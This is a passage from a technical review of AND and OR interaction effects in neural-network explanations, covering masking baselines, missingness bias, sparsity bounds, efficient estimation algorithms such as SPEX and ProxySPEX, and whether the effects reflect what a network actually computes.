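| Odds | 1 | 7.4 | 54.6 | 40.8 |
| Loss (−log of the probability) | 0.69 | 0.13 | 0.02 | 0.46 |

The words look redundant when we measure probability because it cannot exceed 1, so the second word has little room to raise it. If the log odds instead start at −4 with neither word present, they rise to −2 with either word and 0 with both, and the pair's effect on the probability becomes +0.28. The words now appear to reinforce each other, although each still adds 2 to the log odds.

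A good argument for using log odds is that if two pieces of evidence are independent within each class, their contributions to the log odds add up, by Bayes' theorem. An interaction on this scale is therefore a departure from independent evidence. But log odds magnify differences between near-certain answers. A rise in probability from 0.9999 to 0.99999 adds 2.3 to the log odds, slightly more than a rise from 0.5 to 0.9.

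Ren and colleagues and Zhang and colleagues list raw class scores as an alternative, but these have a less obvious problem. A classifier's probabilities depend only on the differences between its class scores, so adding the same amount to every score leaves the probabilities unchanged, even if the amount varies from one masked input to the next. Two networks can therefore give identical probabilities on every masked input and have completely different AND effects on a class's raw score.

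Gevaert and Saeys treat this choice as part of the definition of an explanation method. Besides the output, a researcher can explain the loss on one input, the average loss over a dataset, or the variance of the output. They point out that a variable may change a model's output a great deal without improving the model's accuracy. If a variable never changes the explained output on any masked input, all its effects are zero, and they remain zero on any other scale that depends only on that output.

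### What counts as one variable

The phrase "take it easy" adds 3 to the score only when all three words are present. If each word is a variable, this effect has order 3. If "take it" is one variable and "easy" another, it has order 2. If the whole phrase is one variable, it has order 1 and there is no interaction. The order of an effect is therefore meaningful only relative to the choice of variables, and an explanation cannot show interactions within a variable.

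When people choose the units to mask, their choice affects what the interactions can show. Zhang and colleagues select meaningful phrases from each prompt by hand and mask each one as a whole. They suggest that the interactions can be read roughly as phrases the network has learned. Interactions between the selected phrases may be evidence of this, but the grouping of words within each phrase is not, because people chose it before running the model.

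Leaving variables out of N also changes the effects. In the running example, suppose variable 3 is never masked. The output is then 0 when variables 1 and 2 are both masked, 5 when only variable 2 is masked, 2 when only variable 1 is masked, and 5 when neither is masked. Variable 1 therefore has an effect of 5, which is its original effect of 2 plus its joint effect of 3 with variable 3. In general, the effect of any set includes its joint effects with the variables that are never masked.

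In their 2024 experiments, Ren and colleagues choose ten words at random from each sentence, excluding punctuation and stop words (common words such as "it" and "the"). In "take it easy", the word "it" would be background, and the three-word effect would appear as a pair effect of "take" and "easy". For images, they divide the features into an 8 × 8 grid and choose ten patches from the central part, so interactions with the other 54 patches are also counted at too low an order.

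Merging blocks is the alternative when an experiment has to cover the whole image. To test how the average output changes with masking, Zhang and colleagues joined the 25 blocks of their grid into twelve pairs and one single block. This left only 8,192 masked inputs, but it hid any interaction between the two blocks in a pair.

### Replacing a variable by an average

A fixed baseline value is only one way to remove a variable. Gevaert and Saeys define a *removal operator* as any rule that turns the model f into a new function that no longer depends on the removed variables. Removing nothing must leave f unchanged. They then build one function g_S for each group, starting with the smallest:

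g_S = (f with everything outside S removed) − Σ g_T over all proper subsets T of S.

The functions add up to f, and each depends only on the variables in its group. At a given input, the value of g_S is the AND effect of S, with v(S) defined by that removal rule. Gevaert and Saeys also prove the converse, that every way of splitting functions into parts of this kind comes from some choice of removal operators. The mathematics therefore applies equally to all such decompositions and does not determine which form of removal is right.

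Three common rules show what is at stake:

- **Fixed baseline.** Each removed variable takes one set value. Mathematicians call the result the anchored decomposition, and its parts are the synergy functions of Lundstrom and Razaviyayn.
- **Marginal average.** The removed variables take their values from other examples in the data, and the outputs are averaged.
- **Conditional average.** The same, but only over values that are plausible given the variables that remain.

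The marginal average gives the average of the fixed-baseline effects. If (0, 0) and (1, 1) are equally likely as baselines for x₁x₂ at (3, 2), the pair effect is the average of 6 and 2, which is 4. Using the average baseline (0.5, 0.5) instead gives 2.5 × 1.5 = 3.75. Fumagalli and colleagues prove that the two methods agree if the variables are independent and the function is multilinear, but here the variables are not independent, because their baseline values are always equal.

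The conditional average can create interactions that the model does not contain. In Gevaert and Saeys's example, the model is f = x₁, which never uses x₂, but the data always have x₂ = x₁, with an average of 0. Knowing either variable is enough to predict the output, so each gets an effect of x₁ and the pair gets −x₁. The sum x₁ + x₂ also gets a pair effect if the variables are correlated. For normal variables with mean 0, variance 1 and correlation σ, the pair effect is −σ(x₁ + x₂). Gevaert and Saeys give this effect as σ because of an error in their conditional averages. These effects describe redundancy in the data, which may be useful to know, but they are not evidence about how the model combines its inputs.

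The anchored decomposition, which uses a fixed baseline, never includes an interaction that the function can be written without. Gevaert and Saeys call such a decomposition *minimal*. For example, x₁ + x₂ has no pair effect for any baseline.

Masking with a fixed baseline assumes that one value can represent a variable's absence regardless of the other variables' values, and that the model's output on the resulting mix of original and baseline values is meaningful. It can also give different effects to variables that have the same value and the same role in the model. For example, in the model x₁ + x₂ at (3, 3), a baseline of 0 for x₁ and 1 for x₂ gives x₁ an effect of 3 and x₂ an effect of 2.

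### Do masked inputs tell us about real ones?

A ten-variable explanation uses 1,024 model outputs, and usually only one of them, v(N), comes from a real, unmasked input. The rest come from texts or pictures with parts masked, which may be unlike anything in the training data. Critics object that the effects then describe how the model responds to damaged inputs. Filling the masked parts with values from other examples and averaging the outputs does not necessarily help, since this can combine values that never occur together, as Fumagalli and colleagues note.

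Sridhar, Xue and Wong (2026), in *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations*, illustrate the problem with an image classifier that correctly found a tumour in a brain scan. When they blacked out irrelevant parts of the scan, the classifier's answer changed to "healthy", although the tumour remained visible. Masking systematically pushed the model's answers towards "healthy", even when the researchers left the central patches, where a tumour was most likely to be, unmasked.

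They measure this *missingness bias* by comparing how often a model predicts each class on masked and on clean inputs, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is 0 if the frequencies are the same. For example, if a model calls half of the clean scans and 90 per cent of the masked ones healthy, the divergence is

0.9 · log(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 · log(0.1/0.5) ≈ 0.37.

A model should stop detecting a tumour once the tumour is masked, so a shift is not always a fault. The measure is most convincing when the masked regions are irrelevant, as in the brain scan.

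Sridhar and colleagues found that the bias depends strongly on the fraction of the input that is masked. It is therefore a bigger problem for low-order AND effects, which rely on heavily masked inputs, than for low-order OR effects. Leaving part of the input as fixed background also limits the bias. Ren and colleagues mask at most ten of 64 patches in their image experiments, and Zhang and colleagues mask at most ten of 25 blocks in their main ones. But a fixed background distorts the orders of the effects, as described above.

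Ren and colleagues reply, in the paper on absence states, that an input can look strange to people without producing strange features in a network. They propose judging a baseline by whether it removes old effects and creates no new ones, and they report that white noise triggered far fewer large effects than normal images did. Their reply is a fair answer to the claim that odd-looking inputs must be misleading, but it does not address the brain scan, where the evidence for the tumour was intact and the model did not use it.

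The effects accurately reflect the outputs the model returns for masked inputs, but they may not show how it makes decisions on real ones. Sridhar and colleagues cite work showing that a dishonest developer can exploit this. A model could use race or gender on real applications and switch to a harmless rule whenever an input looks masked. With ten variables, 1,023 of the 1,024 outputs used to compute the effects would then come from the harmless rule.

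The existing remedies are to fill the masked parts with realistic content, to train the model on masked inputs, or to build a model that can ignore missing parts. Sridhar and colleagues propose MCal, which takes less work because it leaves the model as it is and only corrects its class scores z to Wz + b. They choose the matrix W and vector b so that the corrected prediction on a masked input agrees with the model's prediction on the clean one. In tests on medical images, text and tables, MCal reduced the bias and often did as well as the existing remedies.

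If v is a raw class score, the corrected AND effect of a group is a weighted sum of its original AND effects on all the classes, and b changes only the constant. A group with no AND effect on any class before the correction has none afterwards, so a single correction of this kind can resize or cancel a spurious interaction but cannot restore one that masking has hidden. Sridhar and colleagues' better-performing version uses a different correction for each fraction of masked features, which can change the effects more freely. This version is also meant to reproduce the clean prediction, even when the masked part of the input was the evidence for that prediction.

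## How many of the effects matter, and can they be found?

An input with ten variables has 1,024 AND effects, or 2,048 effects with OR terms included, which is too many for a person to read through. The decomposition is useful as an explanation only if most effects are close to zero, so that a short list of salient interactions gives nearly the same outputs. The matching property does not guarantee this, so researchers have to measure it.

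### Counts in trained networks

Zhang and colleagues counted salient interactions in three kinds of trained network:

- four image classifiers (VGG-16 and three sizes of ResNet), on 1,000 photographs, one from each category of the ImageNet collection
- language models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters (Qwen2.5, distilled versions of DeepSeek-R1, and Phi-4), on 100 sentences
- PointNet, a classifier of three-dimensional scans, on 100 motorbikes

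Each image or text had ten variables, giving 2,048 possible effects, and each scan had nine, giving 1,024. An effect was salient if it exceeded the fitting tolerance, which was 2 per cent of the average difference between the outputs on the full and the fully masked input. The average number of salient effects per input ranged from 10.2 to 79.1 across models and did not change much with model size.

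The many small effects could still matter in total. If 1,950 effects were each just below the tolerance and had the same sign, they would add up to 39 times that average difference. Zhang and colleagues therefore kept only the 100 largest effects for each input and compared the resulting sums h(T) with the network's outputs v(T), using

R² = 1 − Σ [v(T) − h(T) − r]² / Σ [v(T) − v̄]².

Both sums run over every masked version of every input, and v̄ is the average output for that input. The bias term r is a constant for each input, equal to the average gap between v(T) and h(T), and compensates for the average contribution of the discarded effects. R² is 1 for a perfect match and 0 for a rule that always predicts the input's average output. R² was 0.997, with a variation of 0.002 between models.

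An R² of 0.997 means that the typical error is about 5 per cent of the standard deviation of the outputs. But R² gives the original input the same weight as each of its 1,023 masked versions, so it could still be 0.997 if three outputs, including the one for the original input, were wrong by a full standard deviation and the rest were exact. Zhang and colleagues chose the 100 effects after running the network on every masked input, so the R² measures how well those effects compress known outputs. It doesn't show whether a few effects can predict outputs that haven't been computed.

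### Would an untrained network give a short list too?

A high R² is not guaranteed. If the 1,024 outputs were independent random numbers, R² would almost certainly stay below 0.7, even if we chose the best 100 of the 2,048 terms and the best size for each.

Independent random numbers are a weak control, however, because real networks respond more gradually to masking. A linear function of ten variables needs only ten effects, even if its coefficients are random. Testing whether training makes the list short would require counting the salient effects in the same networks before training. Zhang and colleagues don't report that count, or one for random functions, in their main text or methods section.

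Earlier work comes closer to a control. In their 2024 paper on how networks learn interactions, Ren and colleagues found that networks with random initial parameters have mainly medium-order effects, and that the first phase of training removes these and strengthens the low-order ones. They rescaled the total strength at each stage, so their curves show how the effects are spread over the orders but not how many there are. *Two-Phase Dynamics of Interactions Explains the Starting Point of a DNN Learning* (2024) models the initial effects as Gaussian noise with the same variance for every set. The effects then peak at medium orders because more sets have a medium size. Ten variables, for example, have 252 sets of five but only ten sets of one. Under that model, about 87 per cent of the effects would exceed a twentieth of the largest one, so the list would be far from short. But the Gaussian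 distribution is assumed for a proof rather than measured.

The fitting method also shortens the list of effects, because it minimises the sum of their absolute values. For any 1,024 outputs, linear programming guarantees that at least one optimal solution has no more than 1,024 non-zero effects out of 2,048. Chen and colleagues found that their fitted effects were sparser than plain Harsanyi dividends from the same networks. Some of the sparsity in the 2026 counts therefore comes from the fitting, although fitting alone could not reduce an arbitrary function to 79 effects.

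### A proof that starts from averages

In *Where We Have Arrived*, Ren and colleagues tried to prove that AND effects must be sparse under certain conditions. They subtract v(∅) from every output and take the average ū(m) over all masked inputs that keep exactly m variables. Their three assumptions are:

- No set of more than M variables has an effect.
- The average output ū(m) never falls as m increases.
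- Masking does not reduce the average too quickly: for m′ ≤ m, ū(m′) is at least (m′/m)^p · ū(m), for some positive constant p.

The proof works with A(k), the sum of all effects of order k. A random set of m variables contains a given set of k variables with probability C(m, k)/C(n, k), so

ū(m) = Σ A(k) · C(m, k)/C(n, k) over all k from 1 to m.

In the running example, the single effects add up to A(1) = 2 + 2 = 4 and the pair effects to A(2) = −2 + 3 = 1. The formula gives averages of 4/3, 3 and 5 for one, two and three visible variables, which match the outputs. The averages rise, and the third assumption holds with p = 1.26.

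The averages determine the order sums, so a limit on the averages also limits the sums. Setting m′ = 1 in the third assumption gives ū(m) ≤ m^p · ū(1), so the average output grows no faster than m^p. Ren and colleagues deduce that each A(k) is at most on the order of n^(p+δ) · ū(1), where δ is a correction term.

A limit on the sum of the effects is not yet a limit on their number, because positive and negative effects can cancel. Ren and colleagues measure how much is left after cancellation with

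η(k) = Σ I(S) / Σ |I(S)| over all S of order k.

If R(k) effects of order k exceed a threshold τ, their absolute values add up to at least τ · R(k). The total of the absolute values is |A(k)|/|η(k)|, which gives

R(k) ≤ ū(1) · |λn^(p+δ) + lower powers of n| / (τ · |η(k)|),

where λ is between −1 and 1. For fixed p, δ, τ and η, this grows like a power of n, while the number of possible effects doubles with each new variable.

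One test of the theory used 1,000 sentences from a question-answering dataset, with ten words per sentence as variables. An effect counted as salient if it exceeded 5 per cent of the largest effect on the same input.

| | OPT-1.3B | LLaMA-7B | Aquila-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentences whose average output never falls | 89.9% | 84.5% | 87.5% |
| Upper bound on salient effects, on average | 198 | 293 | 184 |
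| Actual salient effects, on average | 29 | 51 | 30 |

The measured p was around 0.9 to 1.5. At a threshold of 10 per cent, the bound for a small network trained on tabular data was 229 effects, and the actual number was 54. The bounds were four to seven times the actual numbers, but well below the 1,023 possible effects. The experiments used M = 9, so the first assumption excluded only the effect of all ten words together.

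The second assumption fails for 10 to 15 per cent of the sentences, so the theorem does not apply to them. Their lists of salient effects were still short, averaging 43, 80 and 66 in the three models. A falling average therefore goes with a longer list, but rising averages are not the only reason for sparsity.

### The cancellation factor

The weak point of the proof is η, which nobody has derived from the properties of a network. In the running example, the two pair effects are −2 and 3. They sum to 1 and their absolute values sum to 5, so η(2) is 0.2, and the bound for pairs is five times what it would be without cancellation.

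The averages don't show whether large positive and negative effects are cancelling out. A ten-variable model, for example, has 45 pairs of variables. If the model meets all three assumptions, adding 5 to the effects of 22 pairs and subtracting 5 from the effects of another 22 leaves every average unchanged. The model still meets the assumptions, but it now has dozens of large pair effects. The same change at other orders can make nearly all of the roughly 1,000 effects large. The three assumptions therefore do not imply sparsity unless η is also reasonably large.

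Calculating η requires all the effects, and anyone who has them can count the large ones directly. If the measured values of both A(k) and η(k) are used, the bound becomes the total absolute effect divided by the threshold, which holds for any list of numbers. The theorem adds the limit on A(k).

Ren and colleagues acknowledge that the bound is much higher when the effects almost cancel, and say that it remains useful if η is not exponentially small. In their later paper on how networks learn, they restate the bound as order n^ξ/τ, with ξ usually between 1.9 and 2.2. This version omits η, which makes the theorem look stronger than it is.

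Some evidence suggests that cancellation is strongest among high-order effects, where it would do the most damage. *How Does Parameter Pruning Reshape DNN Representations?* reports that about half of these effects in image classifiers are positive and half negative, so they largely offset each other. The paper also cites the earlier theorem as proof that 50 to 150 interactions are enough for an input, but that range comes from measurements and does not appear in the theorem.

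### The 2026 version of the proof

Zhang and colleagues drop the assumption that high-order effects are absent and allow OR effects as well. They rescale the output so that v(∅) = 0 and v(N) is below 1, and keep two criteria:

- Monotonicity: the average output rises with the number of visible variables.
- Smoothness: the average output does not bend sharply. Its second difference, ū(k+2) − 2ū(k+1) + ū(k), is at most C/n in absolute value, for some constant C.

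For a given sequence of averages, they look for the AND and OR order sums that reproduce it to within the tolerance ε and have the smallest total absolute value. This minimum, M, has nothing to do with the maximum order M in the earlier proof. The number of salient effects is then at most

M / (ηε),

where η is the total absolute value of the order sums divided by the total absolute value of the individual effects.

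They measured η instead of deriving it. For language models, η averaged 0.376 and exceeded 0.1 on 96.6 per cent of inputs. For image classifiers, it averaged 0.247 and exceeded 0.1 on 86.9 per cent. To see how M behaves, they generated 10,000 random sequences of averages for each choice of n, C and ε, and reported the value that M stayed below in 95 per cent of them. They used M as a practical guide to sparsity because η is seldom extremely small.

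Dividing by η and ε makes the bound much larger, though. The order sums must add up to v(N), to within the tolerance, so M is close to 1 or higher when v(N) is close to 1. The bound is then at least about 200 with η = 0.247 and ε = 0.02, and about 500 with η = 0.1. These bounds are below 2,048, but they do not explain why the actual counts are between 10 and 79.

The two criteria partly reflect the task. A classifier that works on partly hidden objects should usually become more confident as more of the object appears, and averaging over many masked inputs smooths out exceptions. Zhang and colleagues conclude that sparsity comes from the task and not from a particular architecture. An untrained network would again be a useful comparison, because it need not meet either criterion.

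### Functions with long lists

Ren and colleagues describe several cases in which AND effects are not sparse. Apart from parity, which the next section covers, they are:

**Noise.** Random irregularities in the outputs give almost every set an effect.

A network might recognise the sky if any one of many blue patches is visible. This one large OR relation becomes a long list of AND effects, as shown above. Ren and colleagues suggest treating the sky as a single concept and removing it before counting the effects.

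**Periodic outputs.** Suppose each of ten variables moves the output a quarter of a cycle, so that v(S) = sin(|S| · π/2). All outputs are between −1 and 1, but 768 of the AND effects are non-zero, and the effect of all ten variables together is −32. A short list of effects would still be enough for a periodic output if each variable moved it by less than a sixth of a cycle, because the effects would then shrink as the order increased.

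Vote-counting rules also have long lists of non-zero effects, even though more evidence never lowers their output. A model that returns 1 if at least two of ten cues are present, and 0 otherwise, has 1,013 non-zero AND effects but only eleven non-zero OR effects. If the model requires at least five cues instead, it has 638 non-zero AND effects and 386 non-zero OR effects. The five-cue rule meets the monotonicity criterion, but its average output jumps from 0 to 1 between four and five cues, so it is smooth only for a large constant C.

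### The cost of an exact answer

Even a short list is expensive to find if one has to compute the long list first. The exact method needs 2ⁿ runs of the model. If one run takes a hundredth of a second, the times are:

| Variables | Model runs | Time |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,024 | 10 seconds |
| 13 | 8,192 | 82 seconds |
| 20 | 1,048,576 | 2.9 hours |
| 30 | 1,073,741,824 | 124 days |

The fast Möbius transform, the variable-by-variable subtraction shown earlier, reduces only the arithmetic done after these runs, to about 10 million steps for twenty variables.

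Large models, many test inputs and the search for an AND-OR split all add to the computation, so most of these studies use about ten variables. Zhang and colleagues used up to 13 to check their criteria on whole images. Small models allow more variables, and *Learning to Understand* (Kang, Erginbas and colleagues, 2024) computed complete lists for inputs with about twenty.

Those longer lists show that a small proportion of the effects can still be a large number of them. When models diagnosed breast cancer, judged the sentiment of reviews or answered multiple-choice questions, a few thousand AND effects were enough for an R² close to 1 in each task. That is well under 1 per cent of the million possible effects, but far too many to read. The comparison with the 2026 counts is loose, because Kang and colleagues used no OR effects and no split chosen for sparsity.

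If only low-order effects matter, a researcher can skip the higher orders. The AND effects of all single variables and pairs depend only on inputs with at most two variables visible, so computing them for 100 variables takes 5,051 runs of the model. Adding all triples raises this to 166,751. But nobody knows in advance which larger sets matter.

### Building the effects into the network

Chen, Lou and colleagues (2023), in *HarsanyiNet*, avoid the search by designing a network whose internal units are AND interactions. Each unit has a *receptive field*, the set of input variables that can influence it, and must meet two requirements:

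- Variables outside the receptive field never change the unit's value.
- Masking any variable inside the receptive field sets the unit to 0.

A unit takes a weighted sum of some units in earlier layers, which are its children. It sets this sum to 0 if any child is 0, and then applies a ReLU. Its receptive field is the union of its children's fields. If a variable is missing, every unit that depends on it therefore outputs 0.

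The network's output is a weighted sum of the units. Because the decomposition is unique, the AND effect of a set S is the sum of weight times value over the units whose receptive field is exactly S, or 0 if there are no such units. A network of this type could represent the running example with units for {1}, {2}, {1, 2} and {1, 3} that contribute 2, 2, −2 and 3. The units' values are never negative, so the −2 would come from a negative weight.

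One run of the network gives every unit's value and therefore all the effects. Dividing each unit's contribution equally among the variables in its receptive field then gives exact Shapley values, which the network was designed to compute. Chen and colleagues built one version for tabular data and another for images. An earlier design, ShapNet, also gave exact values in one run, but only by limiting interactions to a few variables, usually four.

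HarsanyiNet cannot have more non-zero effects than it has units, so the limit on the number of effects is designed rather than discovered. The method also explains only networks of this type, so someone who wants to use it to understand an existing language model would have to train a replacement, whose effects may differ from those of the original.

### Finding a few effects with fewer runs

For existing models, the alternative is to assume that few effects matter and to choose the masked inputs cleverly. This resembles *group testing*, which Robert Dorfman proposed in 1943 for finding infected soldiers. If a mixture of blood from many people tests negative, that single test clears the whole group.

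Masking a group of variables similarly removes every effect that involves any of them. The *Sparse Möbius Transform* of Kang and colleagues in *Learning to Understand* uses this in four steps:

1. Run the model on a planned set of masked inputs and combine the outputs so that the effects fall into bins, with only the total of each bin known.
2. Mask further groups of variables. If a bin contains one non-zero effect, its total either stays the same or drops to 0, and the pattern of drops identifies the variables in the effect.
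3. Subtract each identified effect from the other bins that contain it, which may leave another effect alone in its bin.
4. Repeat until no bin with a single effect remains.

If K effects are non-zero and lie at random among all the sets, the number of runs grows in proportion to K · n. If no effect involves more than t variables, it grows in proportion to K · t · log n. In both cases, the probability of failure provably goes to zero as the problem grows. The savings are large only with many variables. In a six-word example with four non-zero effects, the method needs 56 runs instead of 64. In simulations with 1,000 variables and 100 effects, it recovered every effect with roughly 100,000 runs out of about 10³⁰¹ possible.

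Real effects are not randomly distributed. Kang and colleagues point out that words with strong pair effects probably also appear together in important third-order effects. Noise is also a problem, because many small effects act like random errors in the bins. Kang and colleagues proved a version of their guarantee for noisy bins, but several of the same researchers later wrote in *SPEX* that the method fails in practice because AND effects amplify noise.

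### SPEX and ProxySPEX

Kang and colleagues designed SPEX to avoid that amplification by searching for Fourier coefficients instead of AND effects. The sign of each Fourier term depends on whether a count of variables is odd or even. These terms are orthogonal, so small errors in the outputs cause only small errors in the coefficients. SPEX chooses its masks with an error-correcting code, which engineers use to recover messages from a noisy channel.

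The method assumes that a few low-order coefficients account for most of the output. With the settings in the paper, it needs about 3 · 2⁸ · 5 · log₂ n runs for n variables, or roughly 25,000 for 100 variables and 38,000 for 1,000. All the masks are fixed in advance, so the runs can be done in parallel.

Kang and colleagues tested SPEX on film reviews and two question-answering datasets. They measured R² on 10,000 new random masks per input, so their R² tests prediction, unlike the R² of 0.997 above. For long inputs, SPEX was up to about 20 per cent more accurate than methods with one score per variable. In one text of 128 sentences, the most important order-three interaction it found consisted of the three sentences that human annotators had marked as necessary for the answer.

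Butler, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *ProxySPEX*, reduced the number of runs by about a factor of ten. They noticed that large high-order Fourier coefficients usually come with large coefficients on their subsets. For each large coefficient, they checked what share of the sets with one variable fewer also had large coefficients, and the average was above 80 per cent. Boosted decision trees, which add up many small trees of yes-or-no questions, are good at learning such patterns. ProxySPEX therefore works as follows:

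1. Run the model on between 2n·log₂ n and 8n·log₂ n random masks, or about 1,300 to 5,300 for 100 variables.
2. Train boosted trees to predict the outputs from the masks.
3. Calculate the trees' Fourier coefficients exactly and keep the largest ones.

In the two tasks where Butler and colleagues checked, about 200 coefficients matched the accuracy of the full set. Across four datasets, their method reproduced the outputs about 15 to 25 per cent more accurately than methods that give each variable a single score. It did worse in simulations where the large coefficients were not hierarchical.

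The hierarchy comes partly from the Fourier form. "Take it easy" has a single AND effect, of 3, among all three words. In Fourier terms it has eight coefficients, one for every subset of the words, each with an absolute value of 3/8. This is a perfect hierarchy by Butler and colleagues' measure, although no smaller set of the words has an AND effect. Their finding supports the use of trees, but does not show that when a set of words has an AND effect, its subsets do too.

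### Searching for AND effects directly

*Adaptive Sparse Möbius Transforms for Learning Polynomials* (Erginbas, Kang and colleagues, 2026) returned to AND effects and removed the assumption about random locations. Its fully adaptive method chooses each masked input based on the earlier outputs. It splits the possible sets into those that contain a member of some test group and those that do not, computes the total effect of each part, discards any part whose total is 0, and keeps splitting the rest.

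For s non-zero effects of order at most d, the number of runs grows in proportion to s · d · log(n/d). Erginbas and colleagues proved that no deterministic method can reduce this number by more than a factor of about log s in the worst case. Each run in their first method depends on the previous ones, so they offer a second method that needs up to d times as many runs but can do many of them at once.

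Both methods assume that the non-zero effects in a discarded half never cancel exactly. The running example violates this assumption, because the model returns 5 both on the full input and when variable 2 is masked. A search that tests variable 2 first would discard both effects that involve it, the 2 on {2} and the −2 on {1, 2}. It would find the other two effects but predict 0 when only variable 2 is present, where the model returns 2. A search that starts with variable 1 would find all four effects.

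Effects that are arbitrary real numbers are unlikely to cancel exactly, but redundant words can make them nearly cancel, so a practical method would have to treat small totals as 0. Erginbas and colleagues leave noise as an open question. They tested their adaptive method on digital circuits and metabolic networks with up to 3,719 elements, where the outputs are exact, but not on neural networks.

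| Method | Assumptions | Growth in model runs |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse Möbius Transform | K AND effects at random locations, order at most t | K · t · log n |
| SPEX | Few large Fourier coefficients, low order | log n, at fixed settings |
| ProxySPEX | As for SPEX, with large coefficients on subsets too | n · log n, as a rule of thumb |
| Fully adaptive Möbius transform | s AND effects of order at most d, exact outputs, no cancellation | s · d · log(n/d) |

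Of these, SPEX and ProxySPEX are the ones with tests on long texts, and a simple formula converts their results into AND effects. Writing F(S) for the Fourier coefficient of S, Butler and colleagues give

I_and(T) = (−2)^|T| Σ F(S) over all S ⊇ T,

along with a similar formula for OR effects. The conversion brings the noise problem back, because it multiplies any error in the coefficients by 2^|T|, which is 32 for a set of five variables.

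A second difficulty is that a random mask of a 512-word review keeps about 256 words, and almost never fewer than 200. The AND effect of two words depends on the model's output when at most those two words are visible, which never happens under such masks. An R² close to 1 on random masks is therefore very weak evidence that the converted AND effects are accurate. The same masks suit the Banzhaf interaction index, which weights all contexts equally and equals (−2)^|T| · F(T), with no sum over larger sets.

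## Does uniqueness show that these effects are what the model computes?

Most of the work on AND and OR effects in neural networks comes from Quanshi Zhang's group at Shanghai Jiao Tong University, which argues that the effects are close to what a network really computes. Zhang and colleagues set out this case in full in August 2026. The effects match the network's output on every masked version of an input, not just on the original. Only a few effects are large, so a short list accounts for most of the output. The same effects also appear on other inputs and in other networks, which would be surprising if they were a by-product of the algebra. Zhang and colleagues conclude that one can regard AND and OR effects as "primitive inference patterns encoded by the ANN" (artificial neural network).

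Members of the group have also questioned this conclusion. In their 2023 paper on symbolic concepts, Li and Zhang warned that a dividend might be "just a mathematical transformation" of the outputs, and that no theory ruled this out. They devised several tests, and the results mostly supported the effects, but they concluded that it is "still hard to say that the interaction concept is an essential explanation".

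### Other building blocks give unique answers too

AND triggers are not the only ones that give a unique list of effects, as the OR form illustrates. Another example is the Fourier basis, also called the Walsh basis. Its trigger for a set T is 1 if the masked input keeps an even number of the variables in T, and −1 if it keeps an odd number:

χ_T(S) = (−1)^|S ∩ T|.

Every set function is a sum of these triggers, v(S) = Σ F(T) · χ_T(S) over all T ⊆ N, with coefficients

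F(T) = (1/2ⁿ) Σ v(S) · χ_T(S) over all S ⊆ N.

The formula works because the triggers of two different sets agree on exactly half of the masked inputs and disagree on the other half, so multiplying v by χ_T and summing over all masked inputs cancels every term except the one for T. The coefficients are unique for the same reason.

In this basis, the running example becomes

2.25 − 1.25χ₁ − 0.5χ₂ − 0.75χ₃ − 0.5χ₁₂ + 0.75χ₁₃.

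Variable 3 alone has an effect of 0 in the AND list, 3 in the OR list and −0.75 here. The minus sign means that variable 3 raises the output, by 1.5 on average. All three lists reproduce the eight outputs exactly, and each is the only set of effects that does so with its triggers. The uniqueness comes from the choice of triggers, so it can't be evidence that the network uses them.

The choice also affects how long the explanation is. An extreme case is *parity*, where the output depends only on whether the number of visible variables is odd or even:

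v(S) = −(−1)^|S|.

This function returns 1 for an odd number and −1 for an even number. In the Fourier basis it has a single term, −χ_N. The AND effects are

I(S) = Σ (−1)^(|S|−|L|) · [−(−1)^|L|] over all L ⊆ S = −(−1)^|S| · 2^|S|.

The two signs combine into one that is the same for every L, so the terms for the 2^|S| subsets of S add up without cancelling, and the effect of S has magnitude 2^|S|. The constant is −1, each variable has an effect of 2, each pair −4 and each trio 8. With ten variables, all 1,024 effects are non-zero and the largest in magnitude is −1,024, although the model only returns 1 or −1.

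Adding OR effects does not solve this. Only the AND effect and the OR effect of the full set depend on all ten variables, so only they can contribute to the Fourier coefficient of N. Each contributes plus or minus its size divided by 1,024. The coefficient is −1, so the absolute values of these two effects must add up to at least 1,024, however one splits the output.

A single AND effect among ten variables, however, needs 1,024 Fourier terms, so neither basis is simpler for every model.

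Parity occurs in ordinary language when negations cancel. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model scores "Her acting never fails to impress" as 1 if "never" and "fails" are both present or both masked, and as −1 if only one of them is present. At least three exact descriptions fit:

| Triggers | Terms | Plain reading |
|---|---|---|
| Fourier | 1 on the pair | Each negation reverses the score. |
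| AND | Constant 1, −2 on each word, 4 on the pair | Each word is negative, but together they are positive. |
| AND and OR | Constant 1, OR effect −2 and AND effect 2 on the pair | Any negation lowers the score, and having both restores it. |

To a reader these are different accounts of how the model handles the sentence. The four outputs fit all of them equally well.

AND and OR effects have meanings that people can readily understand. People can check a statement such as "these three words count only together", but few could make sense of a term that depends on whether an odd or even number of seven words is present. This is a good reason to use AND and OR effects in explanations written for people. It doesn't show that a network computes them, because a network's computation doesn't have to be easy for people to understand.

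Zhang and colleagues largely accept this. They allow for other representations and write that the explanation is "not fully equivalent to the true function". They recommend the effects as a tool for analysis, which is a weaker claim than calling them the primitive patterns that the network encodes.

Sparsity could still be a reason to prefer one basis over another. If describing trained networks' outputs took few AND–OR terms but many terms in every other basis, that would suggest that their behaviour really has an AND–OR structure. However, Butler and colleagues found with *ProxySPEX* that Fourier descriptions can be short too. A fair test would count the terms in several bases for the same networks and inputs, at the same accuracy.

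### Different networks can have the same effects

The function v records only what comes out of the model. If two networks return the same outputs on all 2ⁿ masked inputs, they have the same effects, whatever happens inside them. For example, here are two small networks that both compute the running example, using ReLU units:

- Network A: 2 − 2 · ReLU(1 − z₁ − z₂) + 3 · ReLU(z₁ + z₃ − 1)
- Network B: 2z₁ + 2z₂ − 2 · ReLU(z₁ + z₂ − 1) + 3 · ReLU(z₁ + z₃ − 1)

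The first unit in network A responds when variables 1 and 2 are both absent, while the first unit in network B responds when both are present and corrects for counting them twice. The two networks return the same number on all eight masked inputs and for any other values of z₁, z₂ and z₃, so no test based on outputs can distinguish them.

Minimising the sum of the absolute effects gives an OR effect of 2 on {1, 2} and an AND effect of 3 on {1, 3} for both networks. This fits network A well, because it has a unit that detects whether at least one of variables 1 and 2 is present. Network B has no such unit, and its inner workings look more like the AND-only list, which has effects of 2 for each of variables 1 and 2 and −2 for the pair.

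A researcher has to change something inside the networks to see the difference. If we fix the first unit at 0 and keep only variables 1 and 2 visible, network A returns 2 and network B returns 4. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to work out what individual neurons or circuits (connected groups of components) do, and often test their ideas by changing those components.

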